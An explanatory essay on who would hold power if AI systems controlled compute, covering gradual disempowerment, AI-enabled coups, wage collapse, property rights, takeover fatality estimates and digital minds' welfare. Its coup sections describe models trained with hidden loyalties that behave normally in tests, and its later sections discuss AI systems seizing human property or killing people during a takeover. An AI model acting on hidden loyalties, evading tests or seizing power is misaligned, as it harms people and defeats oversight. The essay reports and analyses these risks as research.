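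Culture has also depended on people to believe ideas and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read most of what circulates could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies would also behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

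Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and culture can make one another worse as easily as they can correct one another. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Correcting a problem in one system can also create a problem in another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people's purchasing power but makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it regulates AI-generated media to protect public debate, it gains more control over what people can read about the government.

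Pensioners are a good test of the claim that governments look after people because they need them. Most pensioners no longer work and will not be called on to fight, but democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore underestimate how much protection votes alone give. However, pensioners vote in countries where officials, soldiers and younger taxpayers might refuse to cooperate with a government that ignored an election. After automation, votes would protect people only if somebody could still enforce the result. The AI systems in the police and army would have to obey the courts even if the head of government ordered them not to, and people would need a reliable way to check that they would.

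The argument for gradual disempowerment is mostly theoretical, and there is no historical example of a state that could do without its people entirely. The argument also depends on machines outcompeting people in almost every role. If some essential work always needed people, they could still bargain by refusing to do it.

### How a small group could seize power

Taking over a government usually requires many people, any of whom could refuse to help or warn others. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. A group with enough compute could use AI systems for a project of that size without persuading a workforce that the project was acceptable.

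*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses how control of compute could become political power. The risks it covers are AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

An army might openly train its AI systems to obey the head of state, with no exception for illegal orders. If the head of state then told them to surround the parliament, no soldier would be in a position to refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal much more easily than human ones.

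An AI model could also have a hidden loyalty. Suppose an executive at an AI company has a model trained to behave normally in tests but to favour the executive when it matters. If the company uses that model to help build the next one, the loyalty could pass to later versions, including any that the army buys. 80,000 Hours points out that if the company's AI was much more advanced than that of outsiders, they might find the loyalty very hard to detect.

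People with exclusive access to a model could misuse it without tampering with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their unreleased systems, describes a hypothetical executive who shares unrestricted access to the next model with a few trusted researchers. Without oversight, they could begin using it to gain power for themselves. How much they could do would depend on how many copies they could run. The New Carlisle campus could run roughly 1.6 million agents at once, so an executive who secretly redirected a tenth of its capacity could run about 160,000, more than the peak staff of the Manhattan Project. Today's agents are not equivalent to the same number of employees, but the comparison shows why it matters who can reassign chips.

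A group that controls none of an army's AI systems could try to hack them. 80,000 Hours suggests that a company or country with a large advantage in hacking might disable many military systems at once or turn them against their owners.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, but in several past coups elsewhere, a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. An army therefore protects a democracy only if enough of it is able and willing to act against the plotters. To keep this protection after part of the army is automated, people would have to control enough weapons to stop that part, or the army would have to use AI systems with separate developers and chains of command. If every unit ran the same model, a single hidden loyalty could affect all of them. Courts would also depend on others to act, since a judge can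 declare a coup illegal but needs someone else to stop it.

Rival companies and countries could also limit what one group can do. If competitors are only a few months behind, as Goldstein and Salib believe, they could expose a hidden loyalty or help a government defend itself. They would need to notice in time, which is difficult if the leading company keeps its best model secret, and have enough compute to respond. The lead would also have to stay small. 80,000 Hours worries that the first company to automate AI research could move rapidly ahead, though the effect may be weak.

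Even strong rivals would not protect people from everything. Competing AI companies can all want lower taxes and weaker regulation. A foreign power may deter an invasion without helping citizens whose own government no longer responds to them. Kulveit and colleagues also give competition between countries as one reason for governments to automate.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters could not easily use people to control the systems at the same time. 80,000 Hours thinks fear of this might discourage some people from trying. It would discourage only those who doubted that their AI systems would obey them.

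### Money, threats and advice

Whoever controls compute could influence a government without replacing it. Carvalho describes an extreme case in which AI companies absorb much of the energy and logistics industries and become powerful political actors. They could then do the equivalent of calling a national strike by denying a country access to the AI systems it depends on. If hospitals, banks and the tax office all relied on one company's AI, that company could stop them from working.

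This threat is much weaker if the country can switch suppliers. Carvalho says this kind of concentrated economic power depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competition. Open models would help, because a supplier cannot withdraw a model that the country has already downloaded. But the country would still need enough compute to run it, either within its borders or from a supplier that would not join the boycott.

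80,000 Hours considers a company that becomes richer than everyone else put together. No company currently earns as much as 1% of world income. If one reached 1% and then grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would have half of world income after about 20 years and 99% after about 40. If it doubled every year, it would reach those shares after about 7 and 14 years. The company would have to keep its advantage throughout, and governments would have to let it keep the money. The competition described by Goldstein and Salib could end its lead long before then.

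People may increasingly depend on AI systems to understand what governments and companies are doing. A company could train its AI advisers to favour its interests, or training could produce the same bias unintentionally. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented merger that would give one company 60% of the compute used to train and run American AI systems. Citizens ask their AI advisers about the merger, and the advisers, most of which are versions of models made by the two merging companies, argue persuasively that it serves the national interest.

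The same technology could help people defend their interests. An honest AI adviser could explain a thousand-page bill or point out that a minister's account had changed, and 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could support more direct democracy by combining millions of people's preferences. The adviser would have to serve its user's interests and have access to the relevant facts, which companies and governments may keep secret. Citizens would also need some way to confirm its loyalty, perhaps by consulting models from independent developers. Even good advice would give people little power if they could not act on it. Workers who learn that a law is unfair can vote against it or protest, but a strike would achieve nothing if their employer had already automated their jobs.

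### How worried experts are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. One of the risks was that AI would concentrate power and resources in groups that own or have access to powerful systems. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

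On average, experts gave this risk an 18% probability of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. The 95% confidence interval was 12% to 25%. With practical, cost-effective measures, the average fell to 11%. When all the participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included the centralisation of power, second to weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%.

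The 18% covers other outcomes besides an AI-enabled coup. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The $100 billion threshold is only about a tenth of what companies now spend on AI each year. The category also included an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert might have been thinking mainly of economic inequality.

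The participants were specialists in AI risks, and some had nominated themselves. Only those who claimed expertise in a particular risk estimated its probability. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The survey is therefore better evidence of how specialists rank the risks than of how likely each one is. The participants agreed that AI users are extremely vulnerable to the centralisation of power. They considered companies that supply compute, cloud services or data only minimally vulnerable to most of the 24 risks.

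### Who would be in charge

Each of these ways of gaining power has a different result depending on who directs the compute.

| Source of power | Human-held compute | Delegated control | AI-held compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government revenue comes from compute instead of workers | Owners bargain with the government, or officials control the income if the state owns the chips | Owners pay the taxes, while AI systems on both sides work out the terms | AI systems decide whether to fund the government |
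| Machines replace soldiers and police | A leader or small group commands them | A leader gives general orders and AI systems choose how to carry them out | AI systems command them for their own ends |
| AI systems advise citizens and politicians | The company that trains the advisers can bias them | AI systems choose what to report, perhaps with a bias that nobody intended | AI systems can favour themselves |
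| Who ends up in charge | Owners, executives or officials | The same people officially, but AI systems to a growing extent | AI systems |

When humans hold the compute, voters remain in charge if elected officials can tax the owners and the police will enforce the tax. If the owners can buy or threaten the government, a few shareholders and executives rule. A coup would put an even smaller group in power, possibly one person.

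Delegated control makes it harder to identify who rules. Suppose one AI system drafts every budget, another checks it, and the finance minister signs it. The minister keeps the same legal powers, and voters can still replace the minister, but the next one will probably sign the same budgets. Kulveit and colleagues think this can happen even if every AI system follows its instructions, because no one has instructed any of them to preserve people's influence over the overall result.

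If an AI system were secretly loyal to one person, that person could control compute that others believed they had delegated to a neutral system. For example, a defence ministry might entrust its drones to such a system without knowing that an executive at the company that trained it could command them. A leader could also wrongly believe that he controlled the compute. If he took power using AI systems that had their own goals, he might not discover his mistake until they refused an order. By then, he might have dismissed the soldiers and officials who could have helped him.

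AI systems that hold their own compute would have the same sources of power as human owners, including money to spend and services to withdraw. The systems might use this power to bargain within the law, and voters and courts could then still constrain them as they do companies. But if AI systems also ran the police and army and answered to no one, people could not enforce the law against them.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how far control has shifted by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to understand. These measures could reveal growing delegation, but not whose interests the AI systems served.

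## Would people keep enough to live on if AI systems held the compute?

In the invented country of 100 people, 99 live mostly on payments that the data centre's owner agrees to fund. If an AI system took over the data centre for its own ends, it could stop paying. The 99 would then have to live on wages, property they already owned, taxes that somebody could make the AI system pay, or whatever it chose to leave them.

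### Could people fall back on an economy of their own?

Restrepo argues that total wages could never drop below their level before AGI, because people could set up a zone without AGI and keep working as before. Suppose wages totaled $60 trillion a year before AGI, and 1% of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, move to the zone. They would produce $600 billion a year there, since Restrepo assumes that 1% of the workforce produces 1% as much as the whole.

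The main economy would lose whatever these workers had been adding to output, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they had been earning only $500 billion, moving them to the zone would raise total output by $100 billion. But a competitive market already arranges work so that moving people can't raise output, so the workers must have been earning at least $600 billion. Having the option to move to a zone therefore protects total wages even if nobody ever lives there, although some workers could still lose a great deal.

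Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if both economies need the same finite resources. Suppose a tenant farmer in the zone grows $30,000 of food a year, pays $5,000 in rent, and keeps $25,000 to live on. If AI systems would pay $28,000 a year to cover the land with solar panels, the farmer would have to match that rent and, if food prices did not change, would keep only $2,000. If food prices rose, the farmer would earn more, but everyone would pay more to eat.

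A farmer who owned the land could stop farming and live on the rent. Restrepo uses this point to defend a weaker conclusion, that total income from wages, land rents and other scarce resources would still rise even if AGI did not expand the supply of land and energy. Restrepo adds that people own those resources just as they own their labour, but this is reassuring only if they keep the land.

The economists Benzell and Fradkin find Restrepo's argument naive in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell objects that powerful AI systems might use up the materials that people in the zone would need to get started, and that investors might stop paying for tools and training that make people productive because investing in AI would earn more. Fradkin's objection is about control. Restrepo's model gives people everything the machines produce, so he is not surprised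 that people come out ahead in it. If AI systems took all available resources for exploring space, he says, people might have no planet left to live on.

Even so, Benzell and Fradkin are fairly optimistic about pay. Benzell gave a 70% chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin gave an 80% chance.

### When wages would fall, and how far

Wages could fall well before machines can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy that needs every kind of task, in which machines first take over the tasks that require the least computing and one machine does as much work as one person. If there are four machines for every worker, there are enough machines for the tasks they can do until they can do 80% of all tasks, and workers are scarce in the rest. Beyond 80%, there are too few machines for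 all the tasks they can do, so some workers have to do the same tasks as machines for the same pay. With nine machines per worker, the threshold is 90%. Wages start falling somewhat before the threshold, unless people build machines quickly enough to keep raising it.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, while output grows by about 2% a year |
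| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly and the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

After wages collapse, a person earns the same as a machine. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, that is about 64% less than the initial wage. Someone earning $50,000 a year would drop to about $18,000, a low income in a rich country but still enough to survive on. In the scenario where AGI arrives in 20 years, wages would stay at that level while the economy grew by 18% a year.

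The outlook is worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Korinek and Suh add such a resource to their model, with its owners receiving 10% of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines, although some tasks still need a person. The shortage of minerals makes it unprofitable to build enough machines to keep labour scarce.

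Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that scarce resources could eventually make wages too low to live on. He uses a standard equation for output:

output = A × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

A is the level of technology, and the exponents a, b and c add up to 1. Suppose AI systems multiply both labour and capital by a factor m while the amount of land stays the same. The equation then implies:

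new wage ÷ old wage = m^(−c)

If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages in half and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter. Technology would have to double output from the same resources to offset the thousandfold expansion. Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but doubts it could do so forever. Even at 1% a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

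Wages could also fall sharply early on, if AI workers multiplied much faster than the factories and roads they needed. In a production function that ignores land and gives labour an exponent of 0.6 and capital 0.4, wages fall by about 79% if the number of workers, counting both people and AI systems, rises a hundredfold while other capital only doubles. Barnett warns that this version of the argument can mislead, since the same AI workers would build factories and improve technology.

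In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because people die or have fewer children until labour becomes scarce again. AI workers would remove this floor. If a machine could do a person's job using less energy than the person needs from food, an employer would have no reason to pay that person enough to eat.

Barnett guesses that the chance of wages crashing below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These estimates already include the effects of laws that protect human jobs and of customers who prefer human workers. They are hard to reconcile with Benzell and Fradkin's odds unless AGI is a long way off, and nobody has data to settle which is right. The disagreement is mainly over how long technological progress can offset the scarcity of land and energy. It may do so for centuries or hardly at all.

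Some jobs might stay with humans because people want them to. Korinek and Suh, who give priests and judges as examples, find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even under full automation. Benzell mentions a Jewish ceremony in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family, who has to be human. However, payments for such work only move money between people. If AI systems own the farms, people as a group can buy food only with something those systems want, or with income from property or transfers.

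### What people's property would be worth

Suppose AI systems begin with 10% of the world's wealth and people with 90%, and that, after spending, the wealth of AI systems grows by 20% a year and people's by 10%, both compounded continuously. AI systems might grow richer faster because they spend little on themselves and choose investments better.

| Years from the start | People's share of wealth | People's wealth compared with the start |
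|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 77% | 2.7 times |
| 22 | 50% | 9 times |
| 50 | 6% | about 150 times |
| 100 | 0.04% | about 22,000 times |

People would lose nearly all their share of the world's wealth but still become very rich. For anything that AI systems can make in unlimited quantities, the amount of wealth people have matters, not their share. A family that starts with $100,000 would have about $15 million after 50 years, enough to pay for excellent medicine and manufactured goods of every kind.

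For anything in fixed supply, a person's share of total wealth matters more. After 50 years, total wealth is about 2,300 times its starting level. If land prices rose in step with it, someone who was 150 times richer could buy only 6% as much land as at the start, or about two thirds of an acre instead of ten acres. Those who had kept their land would be fine, but anyone who had to rent land, or buy food grown on it, might struggle despite being a millionaire.

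The average also hides people with nothing to invest, since 150 times nothing is still nothing.

In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil accept that full automation would probably make wages collapse, but they still expect most people to be much better off. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where citizens make up 6% of the workforce and live very well on the work of migrants. Qatari citizens can retire at 50, and their minimum pension is worth over $5,700 a month. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

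Qatar is a good comparison for a world where people hold the compute, because its citizens control the gas fields, the government and the police. If AI systems held the compute, the world would be more like a Qatar where migrants owned the gas fields. Citizens might still have savings, but the migrants would decide whether banks had to let citizens withdraw them.

### Would people's property rights survive?

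In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel predict that a few families could come to own almost everything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Dos Capital* that this follows from their assumptions, but he finds several of their unstated assumptions implausible. These are that people would remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions even though AI systems were far more intelligent, and live under a legal system that protected property of any size indefinitely.

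Mowshowitz expects that if AI systems could own capital, they would end up with all of it, because the AI systems seeking the best returns would get them. If people's share shrank too slowly, he thinks AI systems would coordinate to seize it while still respecting one another's property. He notes that this has often happened to groups with wealth but no power. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

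AI systems might have good reason to respect human property. Those that trade with one another would need contracts and property too, and some writers want to give them property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. A system that helped to rob people might worry that a stronger system would rob it next. But this would protect people only if AI systems saw a threat to human property as a threat to their own. A law that cancelled only the claims of biological humans would be easy to write, and every AI system could be sure it was exempt.

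As AI systems grew richer, they would be less tempted to seize people's property. In the example, after 22 years they could double their wealth by taking everything people owned, but after 50 years they would gain only about 6%, and after a century 0.04%. People would be safest from greed once they owned very little by comparison, but by then they would also have the least power to resist. The most dangerous period might be the first few decades, when people still owned a lot and AI systems had become strong enough to take it.

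People could also lose their property legally, even if courts upheld everyone's rights. If AI brokers charged fees that cut the annual growth of people's wealth from 10% to 8%, people would be about 55 times richer after 50 years instead of 150 times. Persuasive AI systems might also convince them to sell land cheaply or sign contracts they did not understand.

### Taxes and payments

Paying everyone in the world $20,000 a year would cost $160 trillion, which is more than the world's present output of roughly $120 trillion. If output grew tenfold, the payments would take about 13% of it, and if it grew 150-fold, less than 1%. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a very small tax would let everyone live in great material comfort, provided people stayed in control and could enforce the tax. If AI systems bid up the prices of food and land, the payments would have to rise with them.

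Barnett and colleagues estimate that a tenfold rise in GDP could fund payments of over $150,000 a year to every American adult, if tax revenue rose in proportion. That would require a new tax system. Present taxes rely on people earning income from work, according to the summary of Korinek's talk *The economics of transformative AI*. When wages collapse, so does the revenue from them, and the government has to tax whoever holds the compute instead.

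Barnett and his co-authors note that rich countries now devote 15% to 35% of GDP to social spending, compared with single-digit percentages in the early twentieth century. They take this as a sign that governments will be generous with the gains from automation. But the trend comes from countries where governments needed their people's votes and work, and where courts could make the rich pay taxes. If AI systems held the compute but were still subject to the law, a government might tax them as it taxes companies. If they also controlled the police, any payments they made would be voluntary. Mowshowitz describes payments to people with no leverage as charity.

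The charity would be cheap. In the country of 100 people, the 99 receive $9.9 million a year out of a national income of $50 million. If the economy grew continuously at 20% a year for 20 years and the payments stayed the same, the payments would take about 0.4% of national income.

### Why AI systems might spare people

Some researchers expect many people to survive even an AI takeover, mainly because keeping them alive would take few resources. Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which assumes that AI systems have seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He thinks everyone would die if the systems did not care about people at all, probably because rapid industrial expansion would boil the oceans or use up the materials that life depends on.

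Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' expansion into space by less than a month. Greenblatt estimates that this delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a tiny preference for keeping people alive might be enough for them to accept it. Such a preference could be left over from training. Alternatively, AI systems might expect to meet an alien civilisation that would reward them for having kept people alive.

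Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a tiny preference at about 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at about 20%. The chance that the preference exists and is enough to stop industry from killing most people is therefore roughly 70% (85% × 80%). But AI systems might also kill people to win, or because they wanted to harm them. Counting all these causes, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would, on average, kill about half of the people alive. These numbers don't measure how likely a takeover is, and he describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

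In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects that a takeover would more likely cause either relatively few deaths or extinction than something in between. His probabilities imply that about 89% of people would die in a takeover.

People might survive but live badly. Greenblatt notes that AI systems with only a slight preference for human survival might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks preserving the Earth would also take less than a billionth of the available resources, though more than a shelter would.

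### Why a low cost might not be enough

Yudkowsky replies to a version of this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded. If AI systems surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for light to reach the Earth would mean giving up less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. Bernard Arnault could give up the same fraction of his fortune, then $170 billion, by sending someone $77, but that doesn't mean he will, because he also needs a reason to want to.

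Nate Soares, also of MIRI, makes the same argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* An indifferent AI system could take the Earth's resources as well as the much larger resources of the Sun. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so killing them might be the easiest way to prevent a rival. A commenter replies that AI systems could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using a trivial share of their resources.

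Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objects in the comments that Soares leaves out the most important question, whether an AI system would care about people even slightly. He estimates that killing people would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of the total resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and even on pleasing gods they doubt exist. Christiano thinks AI systems could easily end up with slight concern for the civilisation that created them, since training produces messy preferences.

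Soares doubts that a small concern for people would help. He thinks that making an AI system care about people even a little, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as making it share human values in general. A system that cared about something resembling people might replace people with improved copies. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car and which survive because some people like them.

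The two sides largely agree on how much energy it would take to keep people alive. Yudkowsky himself calculates that 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would keep every human body running. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems would want to provide it. One reader of Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. If that chance is 15% rather than 85%, the chance that they care slightly and that this is enough to keep people alive falls from about 70% to 12%.

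Christiano has the stronger argument on one point. Arnault has no reason to pick any particular stranger, but AI systems learn from human writing and deal with people constantly, so people are an obvious thing for them to have preferences about. Those preferences might still be unpleasant, and we cannot tell from the behaviour of today's models which preferences would remain in a system that no longer had to please anyone.

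AI systems would lose much more by showing restraint if they were competing with each other. A single system that already controls everything loses almost nothing by delaying for a month. But suppose two rivals each double their industrial capacity every year. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it falls about 6% behind. If capacity doubles every month, it falls behind by half. Each might prefer to spare people and still refuse to slow down first. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. The rivals could prevent it by making an agreement, as long as each could check that the other was complying.

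### Would trade protect people?

People might try to pay for their share of the sunlight by working. Both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, a principle that economists call comparative advantage. The economics writer Noah Smith uses it to argue that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at every task. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* quotes his argument and disputes it.

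Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both work less.

The gains from trade need not be fair, or large enough to live on. If Freedonia offered only 22.5 buns for the 15 hot dogs, Sylvania would have to work 50 hours again and gain nothing. If the Sylvanians could manage only 48 hours, they would go hungry. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* says that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the benefits. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will keep finding work, but accepts that comparative advantage does not guarantee enough to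 eat.

The example also assumes that Freedonia will leave Sylvania alone if they do not trade. A contributor to *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem compares trading only with being left alone, and does not rule out that one side could gain more by killing the other and taking its property. If Freedonia spent one hour fighting to seize Sylvania's fields, and the fields saved it four hours, it would gain three hours, compared with one from trade.

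Trade would protect people only if their work was worth more to AI systems than the land, energy and materials people needed to live. Their work would probably be worth that much while AI systems still depended on people to run power stations and chip factories. Once machines could do that work better with the same resources, people would need enforced property rights, agreements that AI systems kept voluntarily, or AI systems whose goals included keeping people alive.

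### From shared abundance to extinction

These outcomes could also exist side by side, with people in one country living on dividends while people in another starve.

| What happens to people | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Everyone lives in abundance | People can tax AI systems or own a broad share of the compute, and can enforce both |
| Owners are rich and everyone else relies on charity | AI systems respect human property, but nobody can make them or the owners pay for others |
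| People live on wages | Human work stays worth more than food and housing cost, because technology outruns scarcity or customers insist on people |
| People have money but struggle to afford land and food | AI systems respect human property and outbid people for resources in fixed supply |
| AI systems keep people alive on their own terms | They have at least a slight preference for human survival, and no rivalry makes it too costly to act on |
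| Many people die and some survive | AI systems kill people to gain or keep power, or stop paying those who have no property, but some people remain useful, protected or out of reach |
| Everyone dies | AI systems control all essential resources and are indifferent or hostile to people, or a race among them leaves no room for restraint |

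## How does the answer change if AI systems have welfare of their own?

Counting only what happens to people leaves out the AI systems themselves. If some of them are digital minds, whose lives can go well or badly, people might all live in abundance while relying on the work of minds that suffer, and a world with no people left might still contain a great deal of happiness. Digital minds might also come to outnumber people many times over, because copying one takes little more than an available chip.

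### Why minds would multiply with compute

Raising and educating a human worker takes about 20 years. A copy of a digital mind is ready as soon as a computer has loaded the file, and it has all the skills of the original. The number of digital minds could therefore grow about as fast as the stock of chips, or faster if each mind needed fewer chips over time.

The number of AI agents that could run gives a rough idea of how many AI minds there could be, though an agent is not necessarily a mind. At the H200's rate, the New Carlisle campus could run about 3.4 agents per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could run about 54 million agents. If compute kept growing 2.6 times a year, the number would pass the human population after about five years and a trillion after about ten. At New Carlisle's prices, hardware for a trillion agents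 would cost more than 100 times the world's current annual output, so growth would slow much earlier unless chips became far cheaper or served many more agents each.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson models how such rapid copying would affect wages. As in Albrecht's example of chips, investors in his model buy a machine worker only if it earns enough to pay interest and offset its falling price.

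Suppose a computer that can run one mind costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. To cover interest and the fall in price, the computer has to earn about $40,000 a year, or 40% of its price. As long as workers earn more than that, investors keep buying computers and copying minds onto them, and the extra workers push wages down to $40,000. Two years later the computer costs $50,000 and the wage is $20,000. After ten years the wage is about $1,250, which might cover the cost of running a digital mind but not a person's food.

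Under Hanson's illustrative numbers, the economy doubles every 18 months with machine workers and every 16 years without them. His equations imply that the number of workers would double even faster, about every ten months, so output per worker would keep falling.

Owners of capital would do very well. Someone with a fixed fraction of the world's capital and an income of $100,000 would receive $6.4 million a year after nine years, while a machine worker's pay would fall from $40,000 to less than $1,800. However, Hanson assumes, without explaining how, that the owner keeps the same fraction as the total grows. A later review, *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, finds that wages could rise or fall under full automation, depending partly on returns to scale.

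### Life as a copy

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies similar economics to brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of the connections in one person's brain, accurate enough to think and work as that person would. An employer could train one em as a lawyer and then run a million copies. Hanson told Gizmodo that pay would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever it took to make two productive ems compete for the job. If training the lawyer cost $1 million, each copy would need to earn back only $1 of it.

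Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. Ems (emulated human brains) might work 12 hours of their own time a day, and most would be temporary copies that end after a short task. But comfortable virtual surroundings are cheap, so a poor em need not suffer hunger, illness or pain, and Hanson thinks many ems would find their lives worth living. Their own judgment would be weak evidence that their lives were good, since employers would copy the minds that worked hardest and complained least.

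Humans' share of wealth in this world would keep shrinking, but their total wealth would grow quickly. The economist Bryan Caplan complains on Econlib that Hanson barely discusses these humans, although they become rich people of leisure almost overnight. Caplan thinks putting trillions of ems ahead of humans makes sense only if the ems are conscious.

Hanson expected ems to arrive before other kinds of AI were halfway to human ability. Language models have since advanced much faster than brain emulation. His argument about wages applies to any worker that owners can copy cheaply, but his claims about happiness rely on ems having human minds, and a language model may have no feelings.

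Whether people or AI systems held the compute might matter less to these AI workers than one would expect. If people held it, human owners would keep the income beyond the workers' running costs. If people delegated control to an AI manager, the workers would not necessarily be paid more. If one AI system held the compute for its own ends, it could run a trillion other minds as cheaply as possible and keep the surplus. A human or AI owner without competitors could afford to treat the workers better, but would do so only if it wanted to.

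### Minds that gain more from the same resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom consider what digital minds could reasonably claim. They define a super-beneficiary as a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a person can. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gains much more from others' sacrifices than they lose.

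A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary simply because it needs few resources to run. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind on a fast computer might also experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

Designers might be able to make pleasure more intense too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that human pain may have evolved to be stronger than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them as much. A designed mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst human pain. If well-being means getting what one wants, a designer could create a mind whose only desire, one press of a red button, is easy to satisfy.

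Some philosophers would not count such a trivial desire, and there is no agreed way to compare how strongly two minds want something. The low cost of running digital minds is harder to dismiss, because it matters on almost any theory that gives them moral weight.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the claims of individuals with those of groups. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but one of their reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds will be numerous. A trillion digital minds might together have a stronger claim than all people, even if none of them has a stronger claim than a single person. Someone who compares individuals one at a time could therefore accept that digital minds matter but deny that their numbers entitle them to nearly everything.

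### Payments and votes

Even equal treatment could leave people with too little. Divided equally among everyone in the world, $160 trillion a year would give each person $20,000. If a trillion digital minds had an equal right to that money, each person and each mind would receive about $159. Dividing it according to how much each recipient would benefit could be even worse for people, since Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the money needed to support a person for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

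One vote per mind would have a similar problem, because it would give political power to whoever could pay for the most chips to run copies. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and one of them is a digital mind that makes 1,000 copies of itself. The mind and its copies, which at first agree about everything, would have 1,001 of the 2,000 votes and could win every election.

Shulman and Bostrom think society could fairly restrict copying, because it would also restrict humans with the same ability. If anyone could produce a baby from garden waste every few minutes, governments would probably limit births or require parents to set aside money for each child. A digital mind might likewise have to share its vote with its copies. In the town, each would get about a thousandth of a vote, so copying would bring no extra votes. But the copies would have different experiences and might come to disagree,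 and eventually about a thousand distinct individuals would share one vote.

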